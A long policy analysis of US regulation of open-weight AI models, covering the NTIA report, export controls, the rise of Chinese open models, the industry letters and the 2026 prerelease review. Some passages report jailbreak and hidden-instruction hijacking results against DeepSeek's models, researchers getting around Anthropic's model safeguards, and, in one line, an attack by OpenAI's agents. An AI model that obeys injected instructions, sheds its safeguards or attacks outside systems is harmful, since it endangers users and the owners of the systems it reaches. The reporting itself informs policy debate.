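NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and also that it did not show restrictions would never be appropriate. It used a demanding definition of marginal risk. A risk counted only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from other technologies and smaller AI models, and from open models already in circulation. Suppose that a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task is P(new) with the new open model and P(old) with the best existing open one. In the notation used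 earlier, the new model's marginal risk is then roughly

P(new) − max{P(web), P(closed), P(old)}.

Romney's bill, introduced five months later, used a baseline close to P(web) alone, so a model could have failed the bill's test but passed NTIA's.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones is reasonable for a single decision, because a ban cannot recall weights already released. But each release raises the baseline risk against which the next model is compared, so over many decisions this approach allows risk to build up gradually, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later warned. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems did not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

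Evidence on the worst harms was thin. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. Criminals could already download free hacking tools, and in the near term open models might help them most with phishing and similar tricks.

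Another problem with the order's definition was that it left out the small image generators used to make much sexual abuse material, a gap Bommasani and colleagues had also found in compute thresholds. Size was also a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to fall under the definition.

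Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their studies cannot measure the risk of a future model. This concerned NTIA more than any single gap in the data. It admitted that, unless research and monitoring improved, the evidence for restricting a dangerous ability might appear only after a model with that ability had been released.

NTIA weighed this against the drawbacks of acting early. Restrictions could slow research on safety and bias and push investment into more permissive countries, and they would achieve little if foreign developers kept publishing weights. NTIA also argued that a ban would make it harder to collect the missing evidence, because outsiders learn a lot about models from having the weights.

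### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to intervene, rather than restrict them. The government would first collect evidence. Officials would standardise tests and audits, and require them where they had the legal power. They would pay particular attention to closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, because open models were likely to match them within months or years. For each danger, experts would maintain a set of warning signs, with a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses.

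Officials would then compare the evidence with those thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

NTIA said the government would act if the marginal risks of open weights came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The government might stop developers from publishing the weights of some models while still letting the public use them on the developer's servers, or it might require "pre-release model licensing". Licensing open weights was thus an official option, but only at the end of a process that had not started. NTIA added that such measures would burden open developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk. It also listed remedies that did not restrict the weights, such as controls on dangerous materials.

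An appendix to the NTIA report considers a model that helps someone make a weapon. The government's response depends on how much training the person still needs and how easily they can buy the materials. If an average adult could make the weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the only response listed is to restrict models. If the person would need a doctorate, the government would do nothing. If the person would need a master's degree and could buy the materials from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the government could restrict either the models or the materials. NTIA meant these entries as illustrations, not real thresholds.

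The administration presented this as good news for open developers. NTIA's press release (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness", although an NTIA fact sheet (2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's broad approach in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

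### Waiting for evidence when release is irreversible

NTIA accepted that proof of harm from open weights could come too late, and wrote that restrictions work best before any open model has the capability in question. It therefore proposed watching closed models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, while there was still time to keep them out of open models.

That can work only if the government is quick. Suppose that open models match closed ones after L months, that officials need D months to detect and assess a dangerous ability, and that they need another A months to obtain the power to restrict it and use that power. Monitoring prevents the release only if

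D + A < L.

NTIA said only that open-weight models lag the strongest closed models by "months or years", and it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. Governments can take a very long time to act. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and the US Senate never voted on any of its licensing proposals. The lag between closed and open-weight models seems to have become short, judging by how close Kimi K3 came to the strongest closed model in July 2026.

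The plan would also fail if an open model gained a dangerous ability first, since officials would have no earlier closed model to learn from. Even if American officials saw the danger in time, they might have no power over a foreign developer. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions would depend heavily on international cooperation.

None of this shows that NTIA should have recommended a licence in July 2024. Irreversibility makes a wrong decision to publish more harmful, but it does not help identify which decision would be wrong, and NTIA knew of no model that gave someone trying to build a weapon more help than the internet did. The objection is much stronger against the last step of NTIA's plan, because if the warning may come only months ahead, the power to refuse a release has to exist beforehand. NTIA said the government should keep the ability to intervene, but did not examine in detail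 whether export law already allowed it to restrict weights or whether Congress would need to pass a new law. It could have asked Congress for a standing power that officials would use only once a threshold was crossed. That would have kept most of the benefits of waiting and made A much shorter.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open-weight models, to the list of technologies that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, made the change in a rule titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, for which it set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries.

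Open-weight models that anyone could download for free were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The control's threshold started at 10²⁶ training operations and could rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a closed model was also exempt if it took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published open-weight model.

A company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might have needed a licence to copy the weights to a server abroad, but not to post them on Hugging Face, where people in every country could download them. If a competitor had published an advanced model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the company could have exported its own weights without a licence, presumably because a foreign buyer could already get something comparable for free.

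The rule did not apply to publishing weights, which looks perverse given that it was meant to keep powerful models away from adversaries. The gap is easier to defend if open models were expected to stay behind closed ones, since the weights most worth guarding would then be closed. US export controls have also long left published technology and software largely alone. But although the rule made permission mandatory, which Biden's reporting duty had not, it did nothing to stop a developer from publishing a frontier model.

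BIS never enforced the AI diffusion rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed it from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and allied governments had also protested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the licence requirements, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

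The rule nevertheless remained in the federal regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the rule was still part of the regulations, and that the instruction not to enforce it also counted as a rule under a law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction. In February 2026 BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

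BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 as part of a new one. The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies that use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, but it also removes the control on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026; National Law Review, 2026). The BIS press release (2026) covered only chips and computing, and there was little to announce about weights because no company had ever had to comply with that control.

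### The revocation and what it removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Republican Party's election platform had included a promise to repeal the order. The platform came out about two weeks before NTIA published its report, so the report cannot have prompted the promise.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever conflicted with that aim. He also asked for an action plan, and the plan the White House published in July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Trump cited the January order at the start of an order he signed that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

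The revocation did not cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued under export-control powers granted by Congress. The new administration had to deal with that rule separately.

The clearest loss was the order's reporting duty, which had given the government a general right to know who was training the largest models and how those models had performed in safety tests. NTIA's plan depended on this kind of information about closed models. Companies could still share their results voluntarily, but a company with worrying results might have less reason to do so.

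The revocation came less than six months after NTIA's report, so the monitoring programme was still mostly a recommendation. Much of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, notes that the order applied mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Agencies could in principle have continued some of the work under their ordinary powers.

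Agencies had much less reason to consider licensing after January 2025. Under Biden, the president had instructed NTIA to consider when open weights might become too dangerous to publish, and NTIA had published a plan that included licensing as a possible response. No agency is known to have had a similar assignment after Biden left office. This may have mattered more than the missing reports. A licensing proposal needs officials who will draft it, defend it to other departments and bring it back when circumstances change, and the Senate proposals had already suffered from a lack of such officials.

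### Whether a licence would have followed

No one can know what the government would have done if the order had survived, but the Biden administration's record suggests that a licence for open weights was unlikely, at least at first. Its officials studied the question for nine months and recommended against restrictions. Six months later, they were willing to require licences for exporting closed weights, despite strong opposition from industry, but still exempted published ones. The administration was about to lose power and had little left to fear from open-source developers, yet it did not use its last rule to impose a licence on open weights, which weighs against the view that Trump prevented one.

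The argument that the Biden order could have led to licensing, had it stayed in force, rests on later events. By 2026 AI models were much better at cyberattacks, and Trump himself set up a system for testing them before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, makes that system voluntary. Officials following NTIA's plan would have had two more years of company reports by then. They might have decided that some models had crossed a threshold, and licensing was one of the responses on their list.

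Officials would still have needed a legal basis to restrict the publication of weights. The order had used the Defense Production Act to collect information, and using it to forbid publication would have been a much bolder step. NTIA had mentioned export law as a possible basis, but BIS would have had to reverse its own exemption for published weights, and developers would probably have challenged the restriction in court under the First Amendment. A new statute would have been safer, but no licensing bill had reached a vote in Congress.

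## Chinese open models and the American turn towards promoting open weights

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. American companies had pioneered the technique, and few people in Washington or on Wall Street had expected a Chinese developer to catch up so soon. Nvidia then suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

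In April Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, opened a House hearing on DeepSeek by warning against giving Americans' data to a company under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Hendrix's transcript, he added that the United States risked losing its lead in global AI infrastructure if China overtook it in open-weight models. Eight days later the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. Obernolte's first worry called for keeping Chinese AI out and his second for putting more American AI into circulation, and a licence for American weights would have helped with neither.

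### The competition argument

R1 strengthened an argument that opponents of licensing already used and that NTIA had touched on in 2024. They argued that a domestic licence binds only domestic developers, so people who could no longer get good American weights would download foreign ones instead. The risk of misuse would stay the same, and the United States would lose customers and influence.

A licensing law can apply to foreign developers. Romney's bill would have covered any sufficiently large model accessible to users in the United States, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers too. But such laws are difficult to enforce abroad. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, does business around the world and has assets to protect, but a Chinese start-up with no American office could post its weights even if the US government refused it a licence.

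Supporters of licensing can answer that the government could act against the foreign weights. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take them down, stop American cloud companies from offering them, and forbid businesses to use them. Large companies would mostly obey, because the savings from a cheaper model would not justify risking a federal penalty. Criminals would not obey, and they could get copies from foreign sites or from one another. OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* contrasts models with Chinese electric cars, which a government can put a tariff on, and with Huawei's 5G equipment, which it can ban. Restrictions on foreign models would therefore keep American businesses from switching to them, but would do little to stop the people whose misuse a licence is supposed to prevent.

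Suppose that a licensing authority refuses to let an American developer publish a model. Let P(US) be a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task with that model, and P(CN) the chance with the best Chinese open model. If the novice uses whichever helps more, the refusal lowers the chance of success by

max{P(US), P(CN)} − P(CN),

which is zero whenever the Chinese model is at least as helpful. Counting closed models and search engines as further alternatives could only make the difference smaller.

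In 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley drew up their framework, Meta's models were among the strongest that anyone could download. P(US) would often have been the higher number, and the competition argument was fairly weak. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026. Refusing a licence would then usually have achieved nothing, unless a company such as OpenAI decided to publish a model as strong as its best closed one. Chinese developers would probably need some months to match such a model, and licensing would reduce the risk until they did.

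The argument also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models' weights. That became less certain in October 2026, when Beijing proposed export controls on some large models.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration made the competition argument federal policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It reasoned that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them geostrategic value. The plan asked agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models, whereas a licensing regime would have required them to get government permission.

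The practical measures were modest. Agencies would help start-ups and academics get computing power. NTIA, which a year earlier had listed prerelease licensing among its options, would encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The Commerce Department would examine Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship.

The plan did not require any company to publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, but Altman had already told the Senate in May that he wanted to release very capable open models, so the plan is unlikely to have caused the release. A year later, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* complained that American releases were still voluntary one-offs that developers could not plan around.

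### How much Americans use Chinese models

Most of the figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens they process. Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz that the Manhattan Institute cites. By April 2026, Chinese labs' models processed more than 45% of weekly tokens. Uren (2026) reports that in August 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OODA Loop gives nearly the same figure for Chinese models alone, but counts only use by American companies.

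These shares describe only OpenRouter's customers. People who choose a service that makes it easy to switch models are probably more sensitive to price than most, and the data excludes requests from people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, so the Chinese share looks too large. The data also excludes companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, which makes the Chinese share look too small. For this reason, the House committees that investigated Chinese models warned that such data could "drastically understate" their use. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

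Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models processed 60% of the tokens at a thirtieth of the price, they would account for less than 5% of spending.

According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face from February 2025 to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one automated system may download the same files many times and a single copy may serve millions of people.

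The companies that Congress investigated give a better idea of why businesses switch. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and Anysphere built its Cursor coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both companies and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The United States had no licensing requirement for them to escape. Their choices support the claim that businesses will readily use foreign weights, but also show that American developers' freedom to publish weights was not enough to keep these companies with American models.

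Mark Zuckerberg blamed the shortage of American open models on restrictions on training data. In an August 2026 post accompanying Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer, he complained that American labs faced many more of these restrictions than foreign labs did, as KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports. A licensing requirement would probably have made the shortage worse, but could not have caused it, because none was in force.

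### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the figure in testimony to the House select committee. The estimate predates Kimi K3 and compares countries rather than open and closed models. An average over three years can also hide a recent change.

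The UK's AI Security Institute directly compared open and closed models only on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. In July 2026 it put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The Manhattan Institute puts the gap for 2025 at six to ten months. The AI Security Institute's result does not transfer to biology, where a novice must also do laboratory work. For cyberattacks, though, a gap of four to seven months leaves very little time for the monitoring that NTIA proposed.

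In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined how well DeepSeek's models resist malicious requests and hijacking. With common jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to obey an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on the American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing weights does not in itself make a model easy to hijack. These results matter most to businesses whose AI agents read emails from strangers, and less for deliberate misuse, since fine-tuning can remove an open model's safeguards.

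A joint report of two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), contains a more worrying comparison. In September 2026 an American developer, which the committees did not name, reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer found its ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of the danger. The assessment came from a competitor, but the five-month gap fits the British estimate. The committees said that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

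They also described a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is a real case of misuse, but it does not show that the attacker would have failed with a different model. An American licence would not have applied to the weights unless it also covered foreign developers.

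### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusation

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Shares in American AI companies fell.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable, meaning that it had trained its own model on Fable's outputs. He described this as a covert, industrial-scale operation and alleged that Moonshot had gained access to export-restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

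Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had denied the distillation charge the day before and credited K3's gains to its own architecture. ComplexDiscovery reports that several AI researchers doubted the charge because K3 was completed so soon after Fable 5's public release. The House committees were more careful than Kratsios. The House Homeland Security Committee said on 31 July only that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for distillation. The public evidence does not settle the dispute.

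If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling closed American models, the US government could slow them by protecting those models, without restricting anyone's right to publish weights. If they owe it mainly to their own research, a crackdown on distillation would slow them less than its supporters expect.

### The letters of July 2026

On the day of Kratsios's accusation, nearly 200 start-ups organised as the Little Tech Association asked Trump and other officials not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers.

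On 24 July, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by 24 other companies and organisations. The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just used a Chinese open model to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents.

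Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Dell sells the servers. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Hugging Face distributes them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models. Several members of the 2023 coalition signed again, including Meta, IBM and Mozilla.

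OpenAI and Google signed within days, although they depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). They may have had little to lose by signing, since the letter committed no one to publishing anything. It had 77 signatories by 28 July and more than 270 by 3 August, by Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, signed. ComplexDiscovery did not find it on the list, but State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that it signed.

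K3 prompted the letter, but as Just Security pointed out, the letter never mentions China. This let the signatories defend Chinese models without defending Chinese companies. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but did not explain how that standard would work for releases that nobody can undo.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

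Amodei had two main fears. One was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret without publishing weights. The other was that criminals or terrorists would misuse a model, and he accepted that open weights may make this more likely. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help with either, because the people he feared were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. Instead he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release.

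He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not about defence. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population takes years. The Hugging Face episode shows that an open model can help defenders during a cyberattack, where they can respond within hours, but it provides no evidence about pandemics.

Compulsory testing would meet all three conditions of a licensing regime if a public authority barred developers from publishing models that failed. If developers could still publish those models, the tests would only supply information. Amodei did not say what should follow a failed test. He thought that tests should determine whether open models pose an additional risk, and that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt.

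Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's cooperation. Global testing is the most direct answer to the competition argument, because users would have no unlicensed rival to switch to if the rule also bound Chinese developers. It is also the hardest part of his proposal to achieve. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

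In August the investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). LeCun had used the same phrase in 2023. The accusation fits poorly with Amodei's reply on Chinese models, in which he opposed a measure that would have shielded Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors. It applies better to compulsory tests, which closed developers would probably pass more easily than open ones.

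### Proposals against Chinese models

The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), but it does not appear to have gone ahead. SiliconANGLE says this would effectively have banned American companies from using the labs' models without a licence. ComplexDiscovery more convincingly describes the list as mainly restricting exports to listed companies. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to contain the attack in July 2026.

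Officials found it easier to restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The same month two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

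The administration considered a disclosure requirement for private companies instead of a ban on using Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

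The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, the chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

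The committees found that "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance" were driving adoption, and that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Their first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", includes a national initiative that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, government customers and lawful access to the outputs of leading American models for training, a practice known as distillation. The committees also wanted to punish Chinese companies for illicit distillation.

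Lawmakers also recommended that the government ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures would limit where people may use a model, but would not require anyone to get permission before publishing weights.

Uren praised the plan for an American alternative but called the case about security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system can have hidden problems, wherever its developer is based. His criticism is fair with regard to hidden flaws. The committees' evidence on cyber capabilities was more specific, but a ban on federal use would not keep those capabilities from attackers.

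Political pressure had some effect without a law. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies across the economy benefited from them, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

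### Why both sides cited the same models

Chinese models were cheap and good, and as they improved they strengthened the arguments both for and against restrictions. Supporters of restrictions argued that American companies would come to depend on suppliers under Beijing's control, and that attackers would have stronger tools. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. Opponents of restrictions argued that a ban would hurt American businesses, and that licensing American developers would still leave an equally capable Chinese model online.

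In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley asked whether an American company should be free to publish powerful weights, but by 2026 most proposals about Chinese models concerned who could use or buy them. A member of Congress could therefore want Qwen banned from federal offices and still want Meta to publish more, and many held roughly this view. In September a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Even the federal prerelease review of 2026 exempted open models.

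A licence for American weights had few likely supporters left in this dispute. People worried about China would have seen it as a handicap for American developers, and businesses that liked cheap models would have expected it to raise prices.

Some advocates of American open models still wanted checks before release. The Manhattan Institute proposed that leading labs publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Labs could decline, so this would not be a licence. But the proposal addresses a problem that would remain even if American models replaced Chinese ones, because an American model that could build exploits as well as Zhipu's would be just as hard to recall.

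## The US prerelease review of 2026 and its exemption for open models

The Trump administration had promised to let AI companies operate freely, but in the summer of 2026 it began to check some American models before their public release. It announced a voluntary review in June, made Anthropic seek a licence before foreigners could use two of its models, and asked OpenAI to hold back a third model. All three were closed models. The finished review, which officials described to companies in August, exempted open models.

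### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order nearly identical to the one Trump signed on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials had first wanted 90 days of access to each model but cut this to 30 to soften the industry's objections, according to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

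The text published by the White House gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Biden's reporting duty had depended on training compute, whereas this designation depended only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not have qualified.

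The other was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model met the designation and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners." It would work with officials to choose these partners, who would get the model early partly to protect critical infrastructure. Just Security points out that Trump's order set no limit on how long the partners might have the model to themselves. If the developer agreed, the public might never get it.

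The order also barred reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause covered the "publication" of models as well as their release, so it plainly included posting weights. The order did not otherwise distinguish between open and closed models.

Trump gave up little with this clause. He could not lawfully have created a licence without authority from Congress, as Just Security argues, and his order cited no statute granting it. The clause also did not affect other laws, and a later section preserved agencies' existing powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days after Trump signed the order.

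### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days before. He told it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

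Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the government privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. This is one side's account, from an administration that had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since February. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

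The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the export rule could justify a ban on Canadians.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic objection. It is doubtful that Anthropic has exported anything, because people who use Fable receive its answers but never its weights or code. BIS itself had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can distil a model from its answers. The essay's answer is that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source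 code from it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

According to the essay, giving a foreigner a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Commerce therefore seems to have a stronger legal claim over weights that a developer is about to publish than over access to a chatbot, but a much weaker one once anyone can download the weights.

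### The partial release, and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting specific organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic said that the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable, which returned to the public on 1 July with additional safeguards.

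Accounts of what happened to Mythos differ. Modern Action's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, a short digest of news reports, reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models. A Mondaq article from later in July describes Mythos as still limited to approved US institutions. Both could be true if Anthropic kept Mythos restricted after the controls ended.

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. It had planned a general release, but the government asked it to start with the smaller group. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company released the model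 widely the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, and no published order or rule had required it.

### What people said about the August framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. The companies most likely to face the review may also have helped to write its rules. SmarterX, citing a report by The Information, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and jointly sent in edits.

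Officials have said little on the record. Just after the briefing, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the White House had not commented on the exclusion of open models. That week Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said open-source models had a "tremendous role" and the government meant to support American ones, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. His remarks are consistent with an exemption but do not confirm one.

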